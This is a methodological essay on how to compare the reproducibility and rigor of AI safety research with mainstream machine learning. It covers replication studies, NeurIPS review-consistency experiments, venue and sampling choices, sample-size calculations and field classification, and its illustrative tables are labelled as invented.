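*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports on SCORE's easier test, which was for reproducibility. The researchers took a random sample of 600 papers, searched for each paper's data, and emailed its authors if they found none. They obtained the authors' data for 144 papers, or 24%. For another 38, they could rebuild the dataset from its underlying sources, such as census records.

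Analysts tested 143 of these papers. They matched the published numbers exactly for 53.6% and at least approximately (within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original *p*-value) for 73.5%. When authors had shared both data and code, analysts matched the numbers at least approximately for 91% of papers, according to WesternU's summary of the findings, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*

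Those 105 approximate or exact matches are 73.5% of the papers that analysts tested but only 17.5% of the 600 papers in the sample. The 73.5% estimates how often published numbers are accurate, if the tested papers resemble the rest. The 17.5% is the share of sampled papers that an outsider managed to verify. The choice of percentage affects comparisons between disciplines, because disciplines differ far more in how often they share data than in how often their tested papers match. The figures below come from the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones.

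| Discipline | Authors' data available (95% interval) | Reproduced at least approximately, of papers tested (95% interval) | Reproduced, of all papers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 54% (44–64%) | 83% (72–93%) | 41% |
| Economics | 39% (30–49%) | 72% (58–86%) | 23% |
| The other four combined | 15% (12–18%) | 65% (55–77%) | 11% |

Political science is 17 percentage points ahead of the four combined disciplines among tested papers, and 30 points ahead among all sampled papers, where its rate is nearly four times theirs. There are also large differences within disciplines. Political science here includes public administration, where data were available for 5% of papers, compared with 69% in the rest of political science.

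Journal policy may explain part of the gap. Data were available for 16% of papers in journals with no sharing policy, 88% in journals that required data, and 66% in journals that required both data and code. Exact reproduction was also more common in journals with a policy (65% to 72%) than in those without one (40%), although the evidence for this difference was weaker. By 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one such policy, compared with 7% of the other journals.

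Miske and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it can't separate the effect of a policy from the habits of the disciplines that adopted it. Economists who already shared data, for example, would have found a sharing rule easy to accept. It is similarly unclear whether the conference checklists in AI increased code sharing, since it was already rising in the field before the first checklist.

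### Repeating AI experiments

Computer experiments should be easier to repeat than experiments on people, because a second team can run the same program, but the program is often missing or broken. In an early attempt to measure the problem, Raff (2019) tried to rebuild the algorithms in 255 papers from scratch and succeeded with 63.4%, as Coakley and colleagues report. Selecting papers for such slow work can introduce bias, and the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

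In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) reproduced 6 of 7 studies that shared code and data, and 5 of 15 that shared data only. They count a study as reproduced when an independent team reaches the same conclusions by following the original authors' documentation. Coakley and colleagues, who include Gundersen, use the word the same way and don't distinguish reproducing from replicating.

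| Materials shared | Studies reproduced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 6 of 7 | 86% | 49–97% |
| Data only | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15–58% |

The difference is large, but the sample is tiny. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time if shared code had no effect. The direction is believable, because without code a second team has to guess every setting the paper leaves out. SCORE found a similar pattern in the social sciences, with a smaller gap between papers with and without code.

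Shared code can also make a result easier to reproduce even when it is wrong. If the original program accidentally trains on its test data, a team that runs the same program will get the same inflated score. A team that writes its own version may get a lower score and record a failure, even though its test is more informative. Readers therefore can't tell from the 86% and 33% figures whether researchers who share code do more rigorous work.

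### From 22 studies to a whole field

Coakley and colleagues used these two percentages to estimate how much AI research is reproducible. Their software had already recorded how many of the 52,328 empirical conference papers shared code and used open datasets. They multiplied the share of papers with both by 86% and the share with open datasets but no shared code by 33%, then added the results.

In 2014, 11% of papers had both and another 57% had open datasets only:

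0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 ≈ 0.28

In 2024, the shares were 64% and 27%:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

Coakley and colleagues estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%, but they say they inferred this from documentation and didn't test it. Nobody reran samples of papers from 2014 and 2024 to see whether the newer ones could be reproduced more often.

The estimate depends heavily on the 22 studies. If one of the six successes with code and data had been a failure, the success rate for that group would have been 71% instead of 86%, and the 2024 estimate would have been about 55%. Coakley and colleagues' estimate of 7,265 reproducible papers in 2024 would have fallen by roughly a thousand. The low ends of both intervals give 14% for 2014 and 35% for 2024, and the high ends give 44% and 78%.

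The estimate also depends on how papers with private datasets are treated. Coakley and colleagues say these papers can be excluded, but the published figures are shares of *all* empirical papers, so papers with private datasets in effect count as irreproducible. Excluding them means dividing the published figures by the share of papers with open datasets, which was 68% in 2014 and 91% in 2024. The estimate then rises from about 42% to 70%, a considerably smaller increase than the published figures show.

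The estimate still rises over time under all these changes, but only because the method assumes that the two success rates stayed fixed for eleven years. With fixed rates, the estimate has to rise as more papers share code, provided that papers with code have the higher success rate. The rates could easily have changed. In 2014 the few researchers who shared code may have been unusually careful, and by 2024 many may have shared it because reviewers expected it. If only half of the 2024 papers with code and data were reproducible, the estimate for that year would be 41%.

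Applying the same method to AI safety would mean measuring how often safety papers share code, then using the 86% and 33% figures to calculate a reproducibility rate for the field. That rate would reflect only how often the papers share code, so it wouldn't show whether safety results hold up better or worse than machine learning results with the same materials.

### Joining studies that measured different things

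An easier way to compare fields is to collect published replication rates. Cobey and colleagues (2023) reviewed replication studies from economics, education, psychology, the health sciences and biomedicine for the journal *eLife*, and counted each as a success or failure by the definition used in that study. In SCORE, the success rate for one set of replications can be 29% or 75%, depending on the definition of success. If researchers in one discipline tend to pool the old and new evidence while those in another compare confidence intervals, the two disciplines' rates could differ by tens of percentage points for that reason alone.

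Papers on reproducibility often don't define the term clearly enough to compare definitions. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard et al., 2025) examined 49 papers, most of them reports of large reproducibility projects, and found that only 23 clearly defined what they meant by reproducibility. Two-thirds of the papers were from the social sciences, so the review has much less evidence about other fields.

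In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) place whole sciences on a single scale to persuade policymakers to demand better evidence about AI. Their chart divides research into "Science" and "Alchemy" according to whether findings can be reproduced. The fields' positions on the chart are based on very different kinds of evidence.

| Field | Main basis for its position |
|---|---|
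| Physical sciences | Emphasis on theory, and the strict significance threshold in particle physics |
| Mathematics | Reliance on proof instead of experiment |
| Psychology and economics | Adoption of preregistration |
| Biology | A 2016 survey of researchers, adjusted upward because the field has since paid attention to the problem |
| Biomedicine | A survey in which 72% of researchers agreed there was a crisis, and a Brazilian project that replicated 21% of experiments |
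| Computer science | Small reproduction studies, and a count of NeurIPS papers that mention GitHub, a site for sharing code |

Only some of these measure how often results hold up. The surveys record opinions and experiences, and the share of researchers who have failed to repeat someone's work doesn't measure how much work fails. Preregistration might improve results, but it is a practice, not a measurement. Particle physicists' threshold guards well against chance findings, but it doesn't apply to most of physics.

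PaperBench was designed to measure AI systems' ability to do research, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams include it in their evidence on computer science as a sign that the tested papers were hard to replicate. Language models had to replicate selected papers from ICML 2024. They scored 24%, and doctoral students scored less than 50%. A better model would score higher on the same papers, so the models' score is the wrong measure of how replicable the papers are.

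Similar percentages from different projects can also measure different things. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite an economics project in which researchers successfully repeated 14 of 62 studies (23%) from a journal's data archive, and a cancer biology project that managed to carry out 50 of 193 experiments (26%) because missing details and materials stopped the rest. The 26% includes every experiment carried out, whatever the outcome, so it is a completion rate, while the 23% is a success rate.

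The chart's makers call it "indicative" and describe its limits in an appendix. It does little harm as a summary of their impressions, but it can't support a claim that computer science is less rigorous than psychology. Even SCORE, with one protocol, one set of definitions and 164 finished papers, couldn't rank six neighboring disciplines.

### Counting positive results

Some methods look for suspicious patterns in published results instead of running new experiments. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, compared how often papers that tested a hypothesis reported support for it. The rate was lowest in the physical sciences, higher in biology and highest in the social sciences. Fanelli reasoned that researchers in "softer" fields have more freedom to find what they hope to find. Tyner and colleagues found a similarly high rate in the social sciences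 when they recorded every claim in 200 papers. About 2,747 of the 3,066 claims, or 90%, had significant results.

A high rate could mean that authors bury their failures or adjust the analysis until something works. It could also mean that they test ideas that are probably true, with samples large enough to confirm them. The rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. If a share *t* of tested hypotheses is true, and tests detect a true effect with probability *w* and wrongly report a false one 5% of the time, then

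share of positive results = *t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

In this invented example, two fields publish the same share of positive results.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested hypotheses that are true | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of detecting a true effect | 95% | 60% |
| Positive results among all tests | 86% | 21.5% |
| Negative results that reach publication | All | 1 in 22 |
| Positive results among published tests | 86% | 86% |
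| Published positive results that are false | 0.6% | 16% |

Researchers in Field A test good ideas well and publish everything. Those in Field B hide nearly all their failures, and about one in six of the field's published positive results is false. To tell the two fields apart, researchers could replicate a sample of studies from each, or look at studies that journals accepted before anyone knew the results.

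The count would be harder in AI. Only 17 of the 400 conference papers that Gundersen and Kjensmo scored by hand stated a hypothesis, so a survey like Fanelli's would have to leave out nearly all of them. "Positive" is also ambiguous in safety research. A team that tests whether a model will deceive its users may find it easier to publish evidence of deception than evidence of honesty, while a team that tests a new safeguard will prefer to find that it works. These biases could cancel out, making the field's overall rate look unbiased.

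### Why p-values carry over poorly

Other methods look at how *p*-values are distributed across many papers. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If no effects were real, significant *p*-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with a fifth below 0.01 and a fifth above 0.04. If all the effects were real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, about 74% of the significant *p*-values would be below 0.01 and 3% above 0.04. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers kept adjusting their analyses until their results were significant.

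Machine learning papers seldom contain the numbers required for these methods. Király and colleagues found a formal comparison of methods in only 4 of 120 NIPS papers from 2017. At that rate, a sample of 100 papers would include about three with one, probably written by researchers who care more about statistics than most.

Machine learning also has a different standard for publication. Psychology researchers have often needed a *p*-value under 0.05 to get published, so any manipulation should produce a cluster of *p*-values near 0.05. Machine learning researchers who propose a new method usually need to beat the previous method's score. They can do this by tuning their own method more than its rivals or by reporting the most favorable benchmarks, and neither tactic produces such a cluster.

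Even a correct *p*-value may not account for the variation that matters. Suppose one model gets 90% of 10,000 test questions right and another gets 91%. If the models' errors are independent, *p* is about 0.016. With 100,000 questions and the same scores, *p* would be far below one in a billion. Both calculations account only for variation from the choice of test questions. If retraining either model with a different random seed typically moves its score by a percentage point, a one-point gap between two single runs is unremarkable (*p* near 0.5). A collection of tiny *p*-values from large test sets could therefore look like strong evidence even if most of the improvements would disappear on retraining.

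These methods best suit AI research that resembles psychology, such as experiments on whether a chatbot changes people's opinions. If safety researchers run more of these experiments than other machine learning researchers, a comparison based on *p*-values would mostly compare human studies in AI safety with a few unusual papers from the rest of machine learning.

### Which AI safety studies anyone can repeat

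Safety studies are easiest to repeat when they use models that anyone can download and the authors share their code. Much interpretability research can be done this way. A second team can load the same model, run the same analysis, then try another model to see whether the finding generalizes.

A test of a commercial model can be repeated only while the company offers the same version. After that, a team has to use a newer model, and a different result could mean that the original was wrong or that the company fixed the problem. SCORE's researchers faced a similar question about whether to repeat a 2009 study that used President Obama as its example with Obama again or with the current president. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about. If a claim is about language models in general, a team should still be able to test it on a newer model, but a claim about one version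 may become impossible to test.

Outsiders can't repeat experiments on a model that a company never released. They may also lack the prompts for a dangerous attack, which researchers sometimes withhold for good reason. Conceptual arguments have no experiment to repeat, although readers can check the reasoning. Forecasts can't be checked until the outcome is known.

Reports that a model did something alarming at least once are hard to check with a small replication. If a model deceives users in 5% of conversations, a team that runs ten conversations has a 60% chance of seeing no deception. It would need to run 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A small replication could therefore appear to refute a true report, and a field with many such reports would seem unreliable if its replications were too small.

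Because of these limits, a replication project would mostly test safety papers on open models with shared code, whose authors had already made checking easy. In a hypothetical example, researchers draw 100 papers from each field and repeat as many as they can.

| | AI safety | Mainstream machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sampled | 100 | 100 |
| Papers that researchers can repeat | 40 | 80 |
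| Successful replications | 30 | 48 |
| Success rate among repeated papers | 75% | 60% |
| Possible rate for all 100 papers | 30–90% | 48–68% |

The last row shows what the true rate would be if all the untested papers failed or if all of them succeeded. Safety's rate is 15 points higher among the repeated papers, but its range in the last row extends well below and well above the range for machine learning. Repeating the same 40 papers more carefully wouldn't narrow that range. To narrow it, researchers would need access to the other 60 papers' models and materials, or good evidence that those papers resemble the 40.

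When some papers can't be repeated, a replication project can at least disclose this. Its researchers should draw the sample before checking which papers they can repeat, then report why they had to drop each of the others. Reasons that concern the subject, such as a model that no longer exists, are much weaker evidence of carelessness than reasons that concern the authors, such as lost code.

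## Choosing venues and sampling papers

Researchers need a list of papers to draw from, whether they score papers by hand or with software or repeat the experiments. For mainstream machine learning, a conference's proceedings are the obvious choice. AI safety work appears there too, but much of it comes out first on forums and company websites, and some is never published elsewhere. The choice of venue therefore affects which work the researchers test and how finished that work is.

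### What gets into each venue

The newest venue in the table below is the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research. It opened for submissions in October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the forum post *The Alignment Journal*. Tracks for position papers, which argue for a view, are also recent. ICML introduced one in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025.

| Venue | What gets work in | When work reaches it |
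|---|---|---|
| Main conference track | Reviewers' view of its soundness, clarity, originality and importance | Months after submission (four at NeurIPS in 2021) |
| Dataset and benchmark track | A useful dataset or test, with the required documentation | On a similar schedule |
| Position-paper track | A well-argued view on a question that matters to the field | On a similar schedule |
| Workshop | Fit with the theme, and usually a lighter review | Often while the work is still in progress |
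| Alignment Journal | Correctness, insight and value to alignment researchers | After the preprint, at any time of year |
| Preprint server | Basic screening | When the authors choose, often before any review |
| LessWrong | Little before posting, though votes affect what people notice | At any stage, from a rough idea to a finished study |
| Alignment Forum | Existing members' trust in the author | At any stage |
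| Company blog | The company's approval | When the company clears it |
| System card (a company's report on a model's abilities and risks) | The company's choice of which tests to run and disclose | With the model's release |

Some venues require the things that a rubric counts. The NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks has asked for a public link to the data and a license. According to Winata and colleagues, the track added machine-readable metadata in 2022, disclosure of any use of language models in 2023, and a specific metadata format and a formal checklist in 2025. ICML and ICLR had no comparable requirements for dataset papers. Two equally careful teams could therefore get different scores because one submitted to NeurIPS and the other to ICML. Conferences also enforce such rules unevenly, so a requirement doesn't guarantee good documentation.

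The Alignment Journal's rules would distort a sample in another way. It declines without review any benchmark paper, any model evaluation without a theoretical or conceptual advance, and any interpretability result without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Interpretability was the largest group of safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, so a sample from the journal would miss much of the field and lean heavily toward theory. For now there is hardly anything to sample, since the journal listed four manuscripts under review in October 2026.

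The journal may eventually be useful to people who study rigor, because it plans to publish a reviewer's summary of strengths and weaknesses with each paper. If the authors haven't shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work, the reviewer should warn readers in the summary.

The Alignment Forum mainly screens authors rather than individual posts. Authors have to earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong first, and Transformer reports that a job in alignment isn't enough. At AI companies, approval to publish can depend on a paper's conclusion. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that people avoid starting projects they don't expect to get cleared, so a sample of published work will miss those projects.

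People in the field disagree about which of these filters catches mistakes best. In April 2026 the organizers of the Alignment Journal wrote that conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated, that workshops filter poorly, and that forums give deep expert review only to the most popular work. They were arguing for their own journal and gave no measurements. In the comments on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, one commenter answered a similar complaint about forums by saying that peer review is no better. The commenter had published several physics papers and said the only useful thing a reviewer had ever done was point out a typo.

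### Early drafts and finished papers

A critic who compares 100 LessWrong posts with 100 NeurIPS papers and finds fewer confidence intervals in the posts may be comparing early work in one field with selected, revised work in another. Some of the posts may describe the first week of a project, while the NeurIPS papers come from projects that their authors thought worth submitting. In 2021, nearly every NeurIPS submission got at least three reviews, and authors had a week to respond and further time for discussion. The conference then rejected about three-quarters of the submissions.

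Machine learning researchers mostly keep their half-finished ideas and failed experiments in notebooks and private chats, where a study's coders won't see them, while safety researchers post more of theirs publicly. Counting this material against AI safety penalizes the field for openness, which most rubrics are supposed to reward.

Safety work at conferences isn't a random sample of all safety work. Transformer describes a 2023 post by David Krueger, an AI professor, on why safety researchers outside universities don't publish at machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Authors who never learned the format will therefore be much more common in a forum sample than in a conference sample. Software may also misread forum prose more often than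 conference prose, which would add another difference between the samples.

### Two committees for the same papers

Many people treat acceptance at a leading conference as a sign of rigor. NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its acceptance decisions are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first test as program chairs in 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees, and a paper got in if either committee accepted it. They returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 program chairs repeated the test on a larger scale. They drew separate committees for each paper and didn't tell the reviewers that a second copy existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes this second test.

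| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin, with a Cohen's kappa of about a third in both years. If the conference had run its review again, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected. The 2014 figure is rough because it is based on fewer than 90 acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence put the share that would have been accepted again between 38% and 64%.

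The 2021 figures also have problems. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Authors also knew about the second copy, and some put more effort into defending the copy with better scores, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ. In 50 cases they commented only on the higher-scoring copy, but just two of those papers were accepted, so this behavior alone explains few of the disagreements.

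Committees can split for reasons other than rigor. The 2021 chairs asked senior committee members about papers on which the committees had disagreed, and in 48% of the answers, the members called the paper borderline. In other cases the committees valued the contribution differently. But sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. The chairs rejected four papers for a "fatal flaw" after one committee had accepted them. The accepting committee had recommended one of the four as a spotlight, an honor that went to about 3% of submissions.

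The experiments also put a ceiling on how closely acceptance can track rigor. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' decisions was about 0.345. If the committees judge independently, their decisions can be correlated only because both respond to the same features of the papers. It follows that the correlation between one committee's decision and any fixed property of a paper can't exceed the square root of that figure:

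√0.345 ≈ 0.59

The correlation between acceptance and rigor would reach this ceiling only if rigor were the only thing committees agreed on. They also respond to novelty, importance and clear writing, so the true correlation is probably much lower.

Cortes and Lawrence reached a similar view from the individual reviews. They modeled each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers of a paper see in it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's severity (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). After they adjusted for severity, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. Reviewers had to combine soundness, clarity, originality and significance into one number, and some of the disagreement may come from weighting these differently. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that conferences score rigor and the other qualities separately.

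Sampling only papers chosen for a talk or a spotlight doesn't help. In 2021, the two committees recommended 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for one of these, and they agreed on three. The committees also reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

### How acceptance can create a gap

Random errors in acceptance make each field's accepted papers more like its submissions. These errors favor one field only if reviewers treat the two differently. In this invented example, each field submits 1,000 papers, half of them rigorous, and reviewers are more lenient toward weak safety papers.

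| | Mainstream machine learning | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous papers submitted | 500 | 500 |
| Weak papers submitted | 500 | 500 |
| Rigorous papers accepted | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
| Weak papers accepted | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| Accepted papers that are rigorous | 200 of 250 (80%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |

Someone who scored the proceedings perfectly would still find AI safety 13 points behind, even though the two fields submitted work of the same quality. The machine learning column is plausible. Its overall acceptance rate is 25%, close to the rate at NeurIPS in 2021, and its correlation between rigor and acceptance is about 0.35, well below the maximum possible.

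Reviewers might be lenient in this way if they thought the topic important or didn't know the safety literature well enough to spot a weak argument. They might also be *harsher* on safety papers, because they dislike the subject or find the terms unfamiliar. Being harsher doesn't necessarily change the result. If reviewers accepted 20% of rigorous safety papers and 5% of weak ones, 80% of the accepted safety papers would be rigorous, the same as in machine learning. What matters is how many times more likely a rigorous paper is to get in than a weak one:

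odds that an accepted paper is rigorous = odds that a submitted paper is rigorous × (acceptance rate for rigorous papers ÷ acceptance rate for weak papers)

For machine learning, the odds among submissions are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 4, so the odds among accepted papers are 4 to 1, or 80%. For AI safety the ratio is 2, so the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.

By the same rule, acceptance can hide a real difference between the fields' submissions. Suppose only a third of machine learning submissions were rigorous, against half of safety submissions, with the same reviewers as in the table. The odds that an accepted machine learning paper was rigorous would be 0.5 × 4, or 2 to 1, so 67% of accepted papers would be rigorous in both fields.

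The example also shows why comparing posts with papers is misleading. Within machine learning alone, half of the submissions are rigorous, compared with 80% of the papers in the proceedings. If LessWrong posts were about as rigorous as the average submission, they would trail NeurIPS papers by 30 percentage points even if safety researchers were as careful as everyone else.

Nobody knows the acceptance rates for rigorous and weak papers in either field. To estimate them, researchers would have to score rejected papers too. That is difficult at NeurIPS, which keeps reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors choose to release them.

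### Matching the venues

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing work at roughly the same stage, such as safety workshop papers with other machine learning workshop papers, or forum posts with machine learning blog posts. Workshops may suit this purpose well because they filter lightly, so selection is less likely to distort the result. Winata and colleagues caution that a dataset from a workshop isn't necessarily worse than one from a major conference.

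Venues in the two fields match only loosely. Machine learning has no close equivalent of the Alignment Forum, where people argue about unfinished research at length. Many machine learning blogs explain known results to newcomers or advertise a product. Workshops also differ in how many submissions they accept, and a new safety workshop that needs papers may be less selective than an established one. If researchers in one field publish mostly on forums and those in the other publish mostly at conferences, the fields can score equally within each type of venue and still differ in overall rigor.

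A second design compares safety papers with other papers in one conference track, where all papers have the same deadline, page limit and review form. ICLR is the best candidate because it publishes submissions with their reviews, including those it rejects, so researchers can sample from all submissions instead of only the accepted ones. Authors choose a primary subject area, but in 2025 the option that covered alignment and safety also covered fairness, privacy and societal considerations, so researchers would still have to separate the safety papers from the rest. Coders shouldn't see the reviewers' scores, and they should read the version from the submission deadline because authors may revise their papers during review.

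The researchers would still need their own coders even with those review scores, because safety papers and other papers often have different reviewers. The organizers match papers to people who know the subject, so safety papers will often go to safety researchers, whose standards may differ from those of the people who review image classifiers. The 2025 form had a separate rating for soundness, which is closer to rigor than the overall score, but that rating could also reflect two sets of standards.

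This design's larger weakness is that it excludes safety researchers who, for the reasons Krueger collected, never submit to ICLR. Coakley and colleagues also note that researchers may choose a conference partly by its requirements, including its reproducibility checklist, a choice their study couldn't control for. The design can show whether safety submissions to ICLR are less rigorous than other ICLR submissions, but the answer may not hold for work posted on the forums.

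In a third design, researchers follow the same projects from their first public version to the accepted paper. Doing this in both fields lets them see how much of a gap between the fields comes from the stage of the work. The percentages in this example are again invented, and they show the share of projects that report a confidence interval.

| | First public version | Accepted paper |
|---|---|---|
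| AI safety | 30% | 50% |
| Mainstream machine learning | 45% | 55% |

Comparing the first versions of safety posts with accepted machine learning papers would show a gap of 25 points. The gap is 15 points between first versions from both fields and 5 points between accepted papers from both.

Cortes and Lawrence did something similar with the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. They searched a database of papers for similar titles with the same contact author and found 680 of them. Of these, 427 had appeared at other venues, 177 were only on a preprint server, and 76 were online without a venue. The 584 papers they didn't find may have been abandoned, or their titles may have changed too much for the search to match. Forum posts would be harder to trace, because their titles are often informal and some of their authors use pseudonyms.

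Following projects from post to paper also leaves out every project that never became a paper, and those may have been the weakest. Any improvement between the post and the paper may not be due to the reviewers, because the authors also had more time, ran more experiments and read the comments on the post.

The comparison within ICLR is the cleanest of the three designs because the papers are at the same stage and are sampled whether or not they were accepted. To support a claim about the whole field, a study also needs samples from forums, company blogs and workshops, even if the available matches for them are poor.

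### Drawing the sample

After choosing venues, researchers have to decide how to pick papers from them. A simple random sample gives every paper or post the same chance of selection, so it estimates what is typical of those venues. That may differ from what is typical of the work people read, since most papers and posts attract little attention.

A stratified sample divides the list into groups, such as venues or years, and draws separately from each one. This ensures that the sample includes enough of each small group to analyze, but researchers then have to weight each group's results by its share of the full list. Suppose a field has produced 800 forum posts, 20% of which have some marker, and 200 conference papers, 70% of which have it. The overall rate is 30%. If researchers draw 100 from each group and pool them without weighting, they will report about 45%.

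In a citation-weighted sample, papers with more citations are more likely to be selected. Such a sample estimates the rigor of the work people rely on, which may be more useful to a policymaker, who will probably only encounter a field's best-known results. The estimate can be much higher or lower than one from a random sample.

Citations are a poor substitute for quality. Among the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which would weaken any correlation, but even among rejected papers the correlation was only 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

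Raw citation counts also favor older papers and larger fields, and people often discuss forum posts without formally citing them. Researchers could rank work by citations within each field, venue and year, and sample from the top of each list. For forum posts, they would have to use something like votes, which measure members' approval. A sample of "influential" papers one person picked from memory has none of these safeguards.

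Duplicates are a problem in any design that covers several venues, because one project can appear as a forum post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. The Alignment Journal requires a preprint of every submission, and it will consider a conference paper again if the authors have extended it substantially, though adding omitted proofs isn't enough. If researchers list every version separately, a project with four versions is about four times as likely to be selected as a project with one. Projects with several versions are probably more developed, so the field's score goes up. Researchers should group the versions first, sample projects, and decide in advance whether to score the earliest or latest version.

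*Year* matters because practices have changed quickly. If 13% of papers in each field shared code in 2014 and 69% did in 2024, the rates that Coakley and colleagues found at the five AI conferences, a machine learning sample drawn half from each year would have a code-sharing rate of 41%. A safety sample with a tenth of its papers from 2014 and the rest from 2024 would have a rate of about 63%, which is 22 points higher only because its papers were newer.

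A random sample doesn't prevent this, because a young field's papers are mostly recent. The conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, so a random sample of mainstream papers also leans toward the later years. The simplest fix is to draw the same number of papers from each field in each year.

Matching the samples by conference also helps. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers describing their hardware rose by almost 12 percentage points a year at NeurIPS after it introduced its checklist, but by only about 2 points a year at AAAI after it introduced its own. A safety sample mostly from NeurIPS and a machine learning sample mostly from AAAI could therefore differ on this marker even if the papers came from the same years.

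### How many papers a comparison needs

Suppose 40% of safety papers and 55% of machine learning papers have a marker. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such a gap (the test's power), with a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of papers needed from each is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

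where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.40 and 0.55, *m* is 0.475 and *n* is about 173. The study would need 346 papers in all.

With only 30 papers, the margin of error on one field's rate is about 18 percentage points either way. The margin on the difference between two such samples is about 25 points, which is larger than the gap in the example. A study with 30 papers per field would detect that gap only about one time in five. Thirty papers, the minimum for Navaie's registered study, are enough to show that a practice is very rare or very common, but too few for a comparison of this kind.

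The number of papers needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. To tell 40% from 47.5%, half the original gap, researchers need about 686 papers per field. They also need more papers if they test many markers. With ten unrelated markers, each with a 5% risk of a false gap, researchers have a 40% chance of finding at least one gap between identical fields. They can guard against this by cutting the risk for each marker to 0.5%, but then they need about 294 papers per field to detect the original gap.

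All these figures assume that the papers are independent, but papers from one laboratory often aren't. Colleagues share code, templates and habits, so the tenth paper from a laboratory adds less information than the first. The correction for several scores from one paper also applies here. With ten papers per laboratory and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 173 papers are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. Researchers would need roughly 330 papers from 33 laboratories to reach the planned power.

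Taking fewer papers from each laboratory is more efficient. With five from each, the divisor falls to 1.4, and about 242 papers from some 48 laboratories would be enough. But a fixed limit gives a laboratory with 100 papers no more weight than one with five, so researchers who want to describe the average paper have to weight each laboratory's results by the number of papers it actually produced. A field where a few organizations produce much of the work may not have 48 laboratories.

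## Deciding which papers count as AI safety

After choosing venues, researchers still have to sort the papers into AI safety and machine learning, and AI safety has no agreed boundary. Some people count a paper on protecting image classifiers from deliberately altered images as safety research, while others call it ordinary machine learning. In this invented example, classifying such papers one way or the other changes which field appears more rigorous.

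Coders look for one marker in 100 papers that fit a narrow definition of alignment and in 1,000 machine learning papers. The machine learning papers include 300 on robustness, the study of keeping a system reliable when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile. Of those 300, 70% have the marker.

| | AI safety | Mainstream machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness counted as machine learning | 40 of 100 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
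| Robustness counted as AI safety | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 390 of 700 (55.7%) |

Reclassifying the robustness papers turns safety's 20-point deficit into a lead of about 7 points, even though the papers themselves are the same. Reclassifying just 154 of them, at the same 70% rate, would produce a tie.

Reclassifying papers can raise the share with the marker in both fields. If only half of the robustness papers had the marker and the other totals were unchanged, moving all 300 from machine learning to safety would raise safety from 40% to 47.5% and machine learning from 60% to 64.3%. This happens because the robustness papers' 50% rate is above safety's original rate but below machine learning's.

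### Six ways to draw the line

| Method | What it tends to include | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Papers that use the field's words, sometimes in another sense | Relevant papers with a different vocabulary |
| Citation clusters | Papers that cite the same work, whatever their wording | New topics, and safety papers that mostly cite other fields |
| Trained classifiers | Papers that resemble the examples people labeled | Kinds of work that were rare among those examples |
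| Authors' own labels | Papers whose authors see themselves as safety researchers, or want to | Relevant work by authors who don't use the label |
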